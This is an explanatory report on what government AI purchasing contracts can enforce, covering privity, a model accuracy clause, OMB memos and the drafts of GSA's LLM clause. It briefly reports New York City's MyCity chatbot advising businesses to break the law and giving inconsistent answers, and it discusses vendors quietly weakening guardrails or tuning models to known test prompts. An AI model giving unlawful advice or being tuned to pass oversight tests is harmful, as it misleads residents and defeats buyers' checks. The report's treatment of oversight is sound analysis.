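# What Government Purchasing Contracts Can and Cannot Enforce About AI Vendor Safety

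## When a promise in a government contract can be enforced

American governments get most of their artificial intelligence through public procurement, the process of buying goods and services from outside suppliers. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities and found that five of the cities could not build AI tools themselves. Such cities buy or license systems from companies, called vendors. The contract is often the only binding document that sets how well the system must work, what the buyer may inspect and how the deal ends. Many promises in these contracts are hard to enforce, mostly for reasons that predate AI.

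### The life of one purchase

A hypothetical city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about food assistance, rent help and childcare vouchers. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, divides a federal purchase into pre-award, award and post-award phases. A city purchase follows much the same order.

The benefits department begins by writing down what it needs. Careless requirements cause problems later in the contract. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven, a system that picks out possible targets in imagery, without well-defined requirements, and that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables as a result.

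The city then publishes a solicitation, usually a request for proposals, and vendors reply with detailed bids. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, a panel of ten employees scored every bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications, then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. No one is required to ask vendors about AI in particular. One interviewee's team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would make things up.

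At the award stage, the city and the winning vendor sign a contract, which their lawyers mostly assemble from each side's standard template. For purchases below a cost threshold, the city often skips this step and accepts the vendor's terms. The cities in the study had to sign before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, and several of their employees regretted the terms only after harms had appeared.

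During the contract term, the vendor runs the chatbot, and the city checks the work and pays the invoices. When the term ends, the city renews the contract or leaves.

Four kinds of safety terms recur in AI contracts. A testing term requires someone to measure the system against a standard, before or after purchase. An audit right lets the buyer inspect documents, logs or the system itself. A use restriction forbids certain uses, and a termination term states how a party may end the contract. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, offers cities ready-made clauses. A City of San José presentation of its template includes headings for performance, algorithmic bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing.

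Terms like these make up a small part of what governments sign. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), by Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, classifies 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. It classes 77% as boilerplate, 5.3% as transparency terms, which include audit rights, and 2.4% as fairness and accountability terms. These are shares of provisions, so they don't show how many contracts lack an audit right, and one good audit clause in a contract of forty provisions would count as only 2.5%.

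### Clause, statute, memo, usage policy

Public arguments about AI in government often run together four kinds of rule that bind different people.

A contract clause binds only those who signed the contract. For example, San Francisco's standard form, published for reference as *City's Contract Terms*, prohibits contractors from using city data to train AI systems without the city's written consent, but this does not bind a company that never signed.

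A statute or ordinance binds everyone it covers, whether or not they signed a contract. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that bilateral deals lack the public deliberation and staying power of legislation. Laws and contracts can overlap, though. San Francisco's form incorporates the full text of a list of city laws, including their penalties, so a vendor that breaks one of them also breaches its contract.

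A policy memo is an instruction from the executive branch to its own officials. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to include terms on vendor lock-in, privacy and government data in their AI contracts. Those terms bind a vendor only once a contracting officer, the official with authority to sign, change and end a federal contract, writes them into the vendor's contract.

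A usage policy limits what customers, rather than the vendor, may do with the product, and it binds customers who accept it. Whether a government has accepted it depends on the contract. Under San Francisco's form contract, the city's terms override conflicting vendor terms, and anything the vendor includes only by hyperlink has no legal effect. Because AI companies usually publish their usage policies on the web, the hyperlink rule could make a policy unenforceable against the city.

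### The company that did not sign

The hypothetical city will probably sign with an integrator rather than with the developer of the language model. The integrator licenses the model from the developer and builds the chatbot around it. That makes the integrator the prime contractor, the company that contracts directly with the government.

The city has no privity, or direct contractual relationship, with the developer. In the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, the section on *Postaward subcontractor conferences* requires officials who meet subcontractors to recognize the "lack of privity of contract" and bars them from doing anything that alters the subcontract. An article on JD Supra explains that when something goes wrong, the government holds only the prime contractor responsible.

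The usual fix is a flow-down clause, which the prime contractor must copy into its contracts with subcontractors. Suppose the city requires complete logs of every conversation. If the integrator has copied that duty into its agreement with the developer, it can demand the logs and pass them on. If it hasn't, it still owes the city the logs and bears the risk of failing to get them. Either way, the city's claim is against the integrator, so the flow-down helps the city as long as the integrator is solvent and wants to keep the account.

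Governments choose which clauses contractors must pass on to subcontractors, and those choices can predate AI. San Francisco's form requires contractors to copy its audit and record-keeping terms into every subcontract, along with a list of city laws on matters such as wages and discrimination. It does not require this for the article on data, which contains the ban on training AI. The contractor is still responsible for what its subcontractors do, but a model developer further down the chain may never have agreed to the ban.

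Tillipman points to the same gap in military AI. When the armed forces use a model through another company's platform, the terms that matter may be in a separate commercial agreement between that company and the model's developer.

### Who can sue

The parties to a contract can sue to enforce it, but a resident who loses rent help because the chatbot gave her the wrong deadline is not a party.

American law has an exception for third-party beneficiaries, outsiders whom the contract was meant to benefit, but courts are reluctant to apply it when the government is the buyer. *Third-Party Beneficiaries of Government Contracts*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, traces this reluctance to a 1928 New York case. A city had hired a water company to keep its hydrants at a set pressure. When a warehouse burned down, the owner sued the company, saying that proper pressure would have saved the building.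 Benjamin Cardozo, then the state's chief judge, rejected the claim. He reasoned that every sensible city contract benefits the public in some sense, and that a company liable to every member of the public would face a risk far out of proportion to its fee. Many courts now want evidence that the parties meant both to benefit the outsider and to let her sue.

Few plaintiffs can meet that test. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974, on Justia), unemployed Californians sued companies that had taken government money to create jobs for people like them and had not done so. They lost because nothing in the contracts made the companies liable to them. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011, on FindLaw), drug makers had agreed with the federal government to cap the prices they charged certain clinics. The Supreme Court refused to let the county, which ran some of the clinics, sue over alleged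 overcharging. It held that the agreements only repeated a statute, and that Congress had given the clinics no right to sue under that statute, which is a narrower reason than Cardozo's.

The law review note argues that the special rule is unjustified because runaway liability threatens private supply chains just as much, and courts handle the danger there without a heightened test. Outsiders sometimes win, as when tenants in California enforced their landlord's contract with the federal housing department. The parties could also give outsiders a right to sue in the contract itself, a possibility the Supreme Court left open in 2011. San Francisco's form instead has a clause limiting the contract's benefits to the parties.

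That leaves the resident with whatever claim some other law gives her, perhaps against the city. Under the San Francisco form, the vendor must cover the city's losses from most claims connected with its work, so it may end up paying, but only if she has a legal ground that doesn't depend on the contract.

### "Accurate answers"

The resident usually can't enforce the promise, so its value depends on whether the city can and will enforce it. Such a promise works when the contract states it precisely, the buyer can detect a breach, a remedy exists, and the buyer is willing to use it.

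Suppose the integrator's contract with the invented city contains the sentence "The chatbot will provide accurate answers." It fails on precision. Accurate by what source? Does "I don't have information on that" count as a wrong answer, or as no answer at all? A better version would run:

> Each month, at least 95 percent of all questions users ask about the programs in Appendix A will receive a correct answer. An answer is correct if it matches the City's published rules on the day it is given. A refusal counts as incorrect if those rules contain the answer.

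The words "all questions that users ask" matter because they determine what the number of correct answers is divided by. Say residents ask 1,000 questions, the system records answers to 900, and 855 of those are right. The vendor can correctly report 95% accuracy on recorded answers, and the city can correctly report 85.5% accuracy on questions asked. New York City had this dispute over the chatbot in its MyCity web portal. The city's technology office claimed accuracy above 95%. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) put the figure for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%, because the auditors divided by the number of questions asked.

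The rewritten promise is still useless if the city never finds out that the vendor has broken it. Self-reporting is weak evidence here. The New York office's August report recorded no inconsistent responses, yet when auditors asked the chatbot about business trash disposal it first professed to know nothing and then, given the identical question, answered in detail. So the clause needs a second part:

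> The Contractor shall log every question and answer and deliver the complete log within five days of the month's end. City benefits staff will grade 400 exchanges drawn at random. The Contractor fails the month if 29 or more are incorrect.

Five percent of 400 is 20, but the threshold is higher to allow for chance in the sampling. A chatbot that is right exactly 95% of the time will get 29 or more wrong in roughly 3 months out of 100. One that is right only 90% of the time will do so in about 97 out of 100. The city could choose a different threshold, but a lower one would produce more false alarms and a higher one would miss more breaches.

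For the remedy, San Francisco's form already supplies a good deal. The city may withhold payment until the contractor cures a failure, and the contractor must keep working meanwhile. An uncured breach becomes a default ten days after notice, and if the contractor repeats a default it has already cured, the city may terminate at once. All of this would formally have applied to "accurate answers" too, but the city would first have had to prove what the phrase meant. A few more lines tie the remedy to the test:

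> For each failed month the City will pay 70 percent of the monthly fee. After two failed months in any six, the City may terminate for default. The Contractor shall place the same logging duty on the developer of any model it uses.

The promise is now precise, the city can detect a breach, and a breach triggers a remedy. But that remedy is a fee reduction for the city, so it does not help the resident who missed her deadline.

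No contract wording can guarantee that a government will be willing to enforce a promise. San Francisco's form says the city "may" withhold payment and "may" terminate, but doesn't require it to do either, and a non-waiver clause preserves those rights however long the city leaves them unused. An automatic fee cut helps a little because no official has to decide to impose it. But someone must still assign staff to grade 400 conversations a month, and the two parties can always agree in writing to remove the clause.

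In spring 2024, reporters caught New York City's MyCity chatbot advising businesses to break the law. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that it was "wrong in some areas" and kept it online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The AI Now Institute (2024) told the city council that the master agreement with Microsoft was not in the public record, so outsiders could not easily tell what the supplier owed the city.

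A related set of contracts is a clearer example, because its promises were easy to check. The city paid a planning firm $2.5 million under contracts that called for a roadmap, project plans and cost estimates for MyCity. The New York City Comptroller asked for these documents repeatedly over many months and received no evidence that the firm had delivered them. This does not prove that the firm failed to deliver them, and the technology office maintained that it had only ever expected a scan of existing services and a high-level roadmap. The auditors disagreed with that reading of the contracts, and found that the office had amended two of them to add money and deliverables but had never asked to remove any deliverables. The office disagreed with the auditors' recommendation to hold vendors accountable, saying it already did so.

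The chatbot was still running when the mayor who launched it left office. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, moved to shut it down, citing its cost of about half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

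## Federal rules for buying AI: the OMB memos and the GSA clause

The hypothetical city had to draft its own accuracy promise, but a federal contracting officer gets much of the wording from higher up in the government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, sends agencies memos about AI. Agencies turn the memos into contract clauses, and the wording can change a good deal in the process.

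### The memos of 2024 and 2025

Two laws, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, require OMB to guide agencies on using and buying AI. The administration that took office in January 2025 therefore replaced the existing memos instead of just withdrawing them.

OMB issued the older pair of memos in 2024. M-24-10, issued that March, covered how agencies use AI. It required them to appoint chief AI officers, publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, and follow minimum practices for any AI that affected people's rights or safety. Those practices included testing under realistic conditions, independent evaluation and continued monitoring. M-24-18, issued that autumn, covered purchasing and applied to solicitations from late March 2025. President Trump had already ordered OMB to revise both memos, and OMB issued the replacements on April 3, so the 2024 purchasing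 memo was in force for new solicitations for less than two weeks.

The current memo on use, M-25-21, has a single category of "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep a human able to step in, and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice if following it would raise overall risk or seriously hinder critical work, and must report the waiver to OMB.

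The high-impact label depends on how an agency uses a product. The same chatbot is high-impact when its answer settles a benefits claim but not when it drafts a press release, so a company selling a general-purpose model may not know at signing which duties its customer will have. Testing is also difficult because the agency often can't see inside the model. M-25-21 allows the agency to query the system and study its answers, or to give the vendor test data and get results back. The second option relies on the vendor to run the test honestly.

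M-25-22, the purchasing memo, asks agencies for contract terms on several subjects:

- **Testing and monitoring.** Agencies should test proposed systems before award where practicable, and the contract should let them keep checking performance afterwards.
- **Data rights.** The vendor may not use nonpublic government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.
- **Lock-in.** Terms should cover the transfer of data, models and know-how to a successor, along with clear pricing.
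- **High-impact uses.** The vendor must supply whatever the agency needs to carry out the practices in M-25-21.
- **New features.** The vendor must tell the agency before it adds new AI functions to something the agency has already bought.

These are good subjects, but the memo mostly leaves the drafting to the agency. It sets no accuracy figure, sampling method or fee reduction. An agency could follow it with one line entitling it to "monitor performance," which would be about as useful as a promise of "accurate answers."

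### The memo on "unbiased AI"

A later memo is more specific but covers a different subject. In July 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two "unbiased AI principles" for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must admit uncertainty. It must also be politically neutral, and its developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

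OMB put the order into effect with M-26-04, dated December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, an agency buying an LLM must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model card or similar technical summary, guidance for users, and a channel for reporting bad outputs. The memo discourages agencies from demanding model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behavior.

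The order also makes the vendor pay the cost of taking the system out of service if an agency ends a contract because the vendor violated the principles and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time. Neither M-25-21 nor M-25-22 sets a comparable charge for failing a safety test, so a vendor could more easily work out what it would owe for a politically slanted model than for one that gave dangerous advice.

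### GSA's first draft

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the government's central purchasing agency. It runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies across the government order from. A clause added to the Schedule can apply to many agencies' purchases at once, even when an agency's staff would never have written an AI term themselves.

GSA released its first AI clause on March 6, 2026, five days before OMB's deadline. The nine-page draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), cites M-25-22 for the term "American AI Systems" and the executive order for its definition of an LLM. It also requires vendors to supply what agencies need for the impact assessments under M-25-21. Every later version kept the clause's number, 552.239-7001, which marks its place in GSA's own purchasing regulation, the GSAR, a supplement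 to the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

Several of its terms concerned safety in the ordinary sense. A contractor had to report within seven days any change it identified that materially weakened the system's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, increased bias, or made outputs less truthful. Before retiring a model, it had to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the replacement, for 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. The government could run its own automated tests on the live system at any time, using tools the contractor had to supply. Systems that worked through intermediate steps, such as searching the web or calling other models, had to show users a summary of those steps.

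The draft departed furthest from commercial practice in its license, which let the government use the system for "any lawful Government purpose," the standard the Pentagon had adopted for its own AI contracts that January. The system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a vendor's discretionary policies, though the draft said this did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. On a natural reading, a vendor could keep refusals trained into the model, but not filters or account restrictions that existed only to enforce its usage policy.

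The clause also overrode any conflicting commercial terms. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, describes this as a reversal of GSA's decade-long effort to accommodate commercial software terms. San Francisco's form contract has a similar override, but the city does not also demand a license for every lawful purpose.

Most of the remaining text dealt with data and ownership. The government owned everything it typed into the system, everything that came out, and any custom version built for it. Vendors could not train on this material or use it for marketing. They had to keep it separate from other customers' data, limit and log human access to it, and delete it at the end of the contract. These terms matter for privacy, but they don't affect whether the model gives dangerous advice.

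The draft's ideological terms repeated the executive order's principles, but they forbade the contractor to intentionally encode partisan judgments without the order's exception for those the user has asked for. The draft also made contractors liable for decommissioning costs only if they violated these principles. It set no cap on those costs and gave contractors no period to correct violations, although the order had called for a correction period. A vendor that quietly removed a safety filter might still have lost its contract under the ordinary rules, but it would not have owed decommissioning costs.

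### Objections, and two rounds of revision

Industry quickly objected to the draft. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) lists complaints about its broad scope, its unlimited license and its ban on foreign AI components, which extended even to open-source data and research. That ban was also hard to reconcile with existing trade rules. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* that Schedule contractors may generally sell products from countries that have trade agreements with the United States.

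GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and then rewrote the clause. It published the second draft on June 17 in a Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), which invited comments until August 3. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the second draft replaced the license for any lawful purpose with one limited to the work described in the contract. It no longer required vendors to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. It also required the government to give specific written notice, explain its reasons and allow time for repairs before charging a vendor for decommissioning.

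The June draft still drew more than 75 comments, and the most contentious issue was responsibility for other companies' models. The draft divided the supply chain into four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider) and gave each its own flow-down clause. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that these duties would apply to companies with no direct contract with the government.

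*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), published by the trade outlet FedScoop, describes objections from companies that develop AI models and companies that use other firms' models. Nvidia objected on behalf of developers who publish open models, which anyone can download and run. It argued that such a developer might never see government data or know that the government was using its model, so it could not meet the clause's duties and its model would be shut out of federal contracts. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's AI does. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no authority to impose one across the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal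 contractors, said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to disclose intermediate steps.

Palantir and the Coalition are right that a reseller can't control how a developer trains a model. But the government has no contract with the developer, so if the platform company isn't responsible either, the government can't hold anyone to the promise. A workable clause has to make the platform company responsible for something it can do, such as choosing a developer that will sign matching terms or dropping one that won't.

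The final text, which GSA issued in late September 2026 as an update to memo RGO-2026-01, moves some way in this direction. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that flow-down duties now apply only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. The prime contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. The term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared.

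The table compares the three versions. "No change reported" means that Crowell & Moring's comparison (for the June draft) or Will's account (for the final text) lists no change to that term.

| Term | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final text, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and scope of the contract or order | No change reported |
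| Refusals based on vendor policy | Forbidden, with no duty to retrain the model | License that contained the ban rewritten; no separate ban reported | No ban reported |
| Notice of weakened guardrails | Within 7 days | No change reported | Within 7 days |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Kept, with no duty to disclose benchmarks | Kept |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Same | "At any time" |
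| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, uncapped | Capped, and only after notice and a chance to fix | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| 72-hour notice | Of security incidents | Of failure to follow the clause | Of a material violation of the clause |
| Duties of other companies | Prime contractor answers for every "service provider" | Four roles, each with its own flow-down clause | Flow-down only to subcontractors handling government data |
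| Open models | No foreign AI components | U.S. models preferred; incidental foreign open-source parts allowed | Fully open models exempt from foreign-control flow-downs; open-weight models not exempt |

The last row depends on the distinction between fully open and open-weight models, which GSA introduced in the final text. According to Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a fully open model has its architecture, parameters, code and training data available for public inspection. An open-weight model has public parameters, but its training code and data stay private. Many of the best-known downloadable models are open-weight only, so the exemption excludes much of what Nvidia and its allies were defending.

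More than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, had signed a July letter in defense of open-weight models. The Professional Services Council, a trade association, likewise told GSA that the June flow-downs were unworkable for open-weight developers (PSC 2026). The narrower data test addresses part of that complaint, because a developer that publishes its weights and never touches government data falls outside the new definition of a subcontractor. The prime contractor must still satisfy the foreign-control terms itself, which may be hard for a model whose training it cannot inspect.

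In June, GSA had exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, but the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. The clause generally does not cover contractors' internal use of AI. A consulting firm that uses its own chatbot to draft a report for an agency therefore has none of the clause's duties if the agency does not receive or use the chatbot, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

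### What remains of the ideological terms

The final clause asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make an LLM prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts, and to acknowledge uncertainty. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), an article on reactions to the clause, takes its title from procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman's response to the cuts. She said the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and contractually.

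Contractors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles," although GSA has deleted the list of principles from the clause. The government may also still test models for "unsolicited ideological content," an undefined phrase. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed testing for bias but worried that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the final text left room for an official to pressure a vendor but struck a better balance than the drafts.

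The phrase is as vague as "accurate answers," but here the vagueness would favor the buyer. The executive order also remains in force, so an agency can put the deleted principles back into its own order with the vendor.

### Would anyone notice weaker guardrails?

Of the safety terms, the seven-day notice comes closest to what a safety researcher would want. Under the final text, the contractor must report any "material change that materially increases" output bias, reduces safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or degrades the performance or truthfulness of outputs. For example, if an agency buys an assistant through a reseller and the model's developer releases a version that refuses fewer dangerous requests, the contractor is supposed to notify the agency.

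An agency may not get timely notice when a company weakens a model's guardrails. The company that made the change will usually be the first to judge whether it is material. In the March draft of the GSA clause, the seven-day notice period began when the contractor identified the change, so if a company did not compare the guardrails of its old and new versions, the period might never start. A reseller can report only what it learns from the developer. Even a prompt notice can arrive after the weaker model has been answering questions for days.

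The flow-down rule adds a smaller gap. Nvidia's external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, described the company's principle as "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That works for privacy, but guardrails are part of the model, and under that principle a developer whose weights run on the reseller's own servers may not have to give notice. This matters less in practice because downloaded weights stay the same until the reseller replaces them, and the clause binds the reseller. A developer that hosts the model itself can change it overnight, but the flow-down rule covers it because it handles the government's data.

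Because the government has the right to run its own tests, an agency could put the same few hundred dangerous requests to the system every month and spot a drop in refusals without waiting for a notice. Keeping the requests secret, as the June draft allowed, would stop the vendor from tuning the model to them. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice of model changes, early access to the successor and tests run by the buyer. Each is more useful with the others, since notice of a change does little for a buyer who can't try the new model first.

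The GSA clause only "reserves the right" to test, so an agency must choose to do it and find people to write the test questions. The clause also sets no numerical threshold for a material change, so an agency that saw refusals fall from 98% to 91% would have to argue that the change was material.

The final clause is stronger on remedies. It states that "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time," and it drops the June draft's condition about performance issues. An official who sees alarming output can switch the system off without first proving a breach. Suspension suits safety problems best because it stops the harm while the parties argue about fault. It still burdens the agency, whose staff may by then depend on the tool.

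A contractor must also notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. A contractor that misses the seven-day deadline for reporting weakened guardrails may have to report that failure too. This requirement will reveal mistakes by honest companies but is unlikely to expose dishonest ones. It still makes silence riskier, because a contractor that hides a violation would have committed two breaches if the violation were later discovered.

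### How far the clause reaches

GSA adopted the final text as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its codified regulation for a whole group of contracts without waiting for formal rulemaking. GSA's *RGO-2026-01* (2026) instructs its purchasing staff to follow the deviation text in place of the codified version. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier. It will remain in effect until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. GSA does not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison of the old and new wording of its regulations.

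GSA can adopt a deviation quickly and drop it almost as quickly. But once the clause is in a signed contract, it binds both sides until they change the contract, even if GSA changes its regulations. Existing contracts must be modified to add the clause. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule through an update called Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6. In April, when contractors expected an earlier update to include the clause, the law firm Bradley (2026) explained that holders of Schedule contracts would have 60 days to accept the change or risk losing their contracts. If the same period applies to Refresh 34, the earliest deadline would be in early January 2027.

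GSA's deviation does not change the rules for contracts that other agencies write on their own. In late October, contractors and lawyers were still calling for common standards from the FAR Council, which writes the government-wide purchasing regulation, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The article also reports that no federal rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. Several companies that dislike GSA's terms told the agency over the summer that they might have to pursue government work outside its contracts.

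### Do agencies follow the memos?

There is little public evidence, and most of it concerns inventories of AI uses. In December 2023, before M-24-10 existed, GAO reviewed the inventories required by an earlier executive order and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20.

The first inventories under M-24-10 came out a year later and listed more than 1,700 uses. The memo's minimum practices were due at the same time, but OMB extended the deadline by up to a year for about 200 uses, more than half of those that agencies had marked as affecting rights or safety. M-25-21 then replaced those practices with its own list, due in April 2026. An agency with an extension could therefore have run a system for more than two years after the first memo without completing either list. The extensions were lawful, and some may have been sensible for systems that were hard to test, but they suggest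 that "comply or stop using it" was less strict in practice than on paper.

In its 2026 report on AI acquisitions, which also described Maven's loose requirements, GAO recommended that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. The recommendation suggests that agencies did not yet know which contract terms had worked.

It is harder to find out whether agencies write the M-25-22 terms into their contracts. The inventories describe what a system does and who uses it, and federal spending databases record the vendor and the price, but neither routinely includes the clauses. The study of 215 state AI contracts was possible because the researchers could read the contracts. A similar federal study would need the same access, plus a record of how often officials used the rights the contracts gave them.

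## Bargaining power: who sets the terms and whether they spread

A federal agency may not be able to get the hypothetical city's accuracy clause, with its monthly log and graded sample of 400 answers, into a contract with its own chatbot vendor. Every route for buying software starts from somebody's standard terms, and the most common routes start from the vendor's.

### Seven routes to the same chatbot

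The federal government buys most of its AI as a commercial product under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. It gets what companies already sell to everyone, largely on terms they already offer, which the legal publication Lawfare calls generous to the vendor. Jessica Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that Part 12 limits an agency's power to demand more than is customary in the marketplace. The vendor's acceptable use policy therefore applies by default. An agency can ask for broader rights, but the vendor must agree and will often want to be paid for them. The government can insist on broader rights than the public gets, as another Lawfare article points out, but in practice it must then be ready to buy from someone else.

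An article on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the federal rules for commercial purchasing (FAR Part 12) are also badly suited to making vendors disclose model weights, training data or audit logs, because they treat the government like any other customer.

An agency has even less room to negotiate when AI is added to an existing license. Many agencies get AI, such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, as a new feature of software they already use, and the original agreement covers it. To change the AI terms, the agency has to reopen the whole enterprise deal, and few officials will risk their department's email for a better accuracy clause. GAO examined 13 federal AI acquisitions in depth and found that vendors had introduced some capabilities when the agency had no specific AI requirement.

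An agency buying through the GSA schedule inherits the terms GSA negotiated in the master agreement and has little authority to change or add to them. Other existing contracts pose the same problem. *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide*, a summary of GAO's findings, describes how the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then couldn't include the AI terms it wanted, including testing after award.

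A negotiated procurement under Part 15 of the regulation is the best fit for the accuracy clause, because the agency can put the clause in its solicitation and make vendors compete on it. But this route is slow and costly, and according to Tillipman, agencies often avoid it for fast-moving AI purchases.

Other transaction agreements are outside the procurement regulation, so the two sides set the terms by negotiation. The Pentagon used them in 2025 for deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. This freedom helps whichever side has more bargaining power, whether that is an agency seeking broad rights or a company seeking restrictions.

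State and local governments can also use cooperative purchasing, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and other governments adopt the resulting contract. The Federation of American Scientists report warns that this can lock many jurisdictions into the same terms, and some of the contracts the report covers run for a decade or more. If the first state did not negotiate an audit right, every government that adopted its contract lacks one too.

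The last route, buying below a cost threshold or paying nothing, usually involves no negotiation at all.

Federal policy has been moving agencies toward the purchasing methods that involve the least bargaining. GAO reports that executive orders in March and April 2025 told agencies to consolidate purchasing in GSA and to buy commercial products as far as practicable. Changes to the procurement regulation now generally require agencies to buy commercially when possible, and in some circumstances to use the GSA schedule. This saves time and reduces duplicated effort, but it also makes one negotiation at GSA matter far more than thousands of smaller ones in the agencies.

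### What happened in seven cities

Johnson and colleagues look most closely at how the local routes work. They interviewed the 19 city employees for 60 to 90 minutes each between December 2023 and June 2024, and checked what they heard against cities' handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. They began with their own contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more.

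That method favors cities whose staff already know researchers. Ten of the 19 interviewees worked in cities of more than half a million people, and the authors say their sample probably doesn't represent most local governments. They interviewed no vendors, so the accounts of refusal come from one side. They also collected anecdotes rather than purchase records, so their conclusion that cities acquire most AI without a formal competition is a judgment from the interviews, not a measured share.

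Purchases below a cost threshold often skipped negotiation, as did those that "piggybacked" on another government's contract. The small purchases included cheap subscriptions, free services such as ChatGPT, and donations. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift. In one city, the IT department often learned of small purchases only after other departments had made them. Another city centrally reviewed everything involving a vendor, including donations.

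A procurement director told researchers that purchasing thresholds exist to "triage risk" by dollar value. This works better for office chairs than for AI, where a small purchase can do serious damage. An employee in one city used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to a company that was allowed to use the recordings to improve its models.

Vendors sometimes cooperated when cities did ask for information or changes, but the researchers heard many more stories of refusal. One drone company openly described where its system performed poorly, and the city rewrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of those places. Other vendors cited intellectual property to avoid answering basic questions, and vendors also declined to break down accuracy by demographic group or to say whether they would train models on city data. One city that was struggling to reach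 its vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

Cities had the least leverage over contracts they had already signed. Some vendors added AI features to existing products and refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because its staff were uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. It could do this because video-calling services are fairly easy to replace. Several other cities struggled to turn off AI features built into software they depended on for daily work.

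Much of a city's leverage depended on its own rules. Rebecca, a pseudonymous data chief, worked in a city that required an AI review before purchase. When a vendor told her that basic performance information was "proprietary," she rejected the product. Reviewers elsewhere reached similar judgments about vendors but had no authority over the decision, so vendors had little reason to answer them, and many of those purchases went ahead.

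### The GovAI Coalition's questionnaire

A vendor can easily refuse one city, so some cities tried asking together. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page, the city's privacy staff found vendors hesitant to answer questions about privacy and data use, and learned that other governments had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met in November 2023. The coalition had more than 150 members when it published its first templates in March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), in a publication co-written by someone who worked on AI for San José. Membership has since passed 600.

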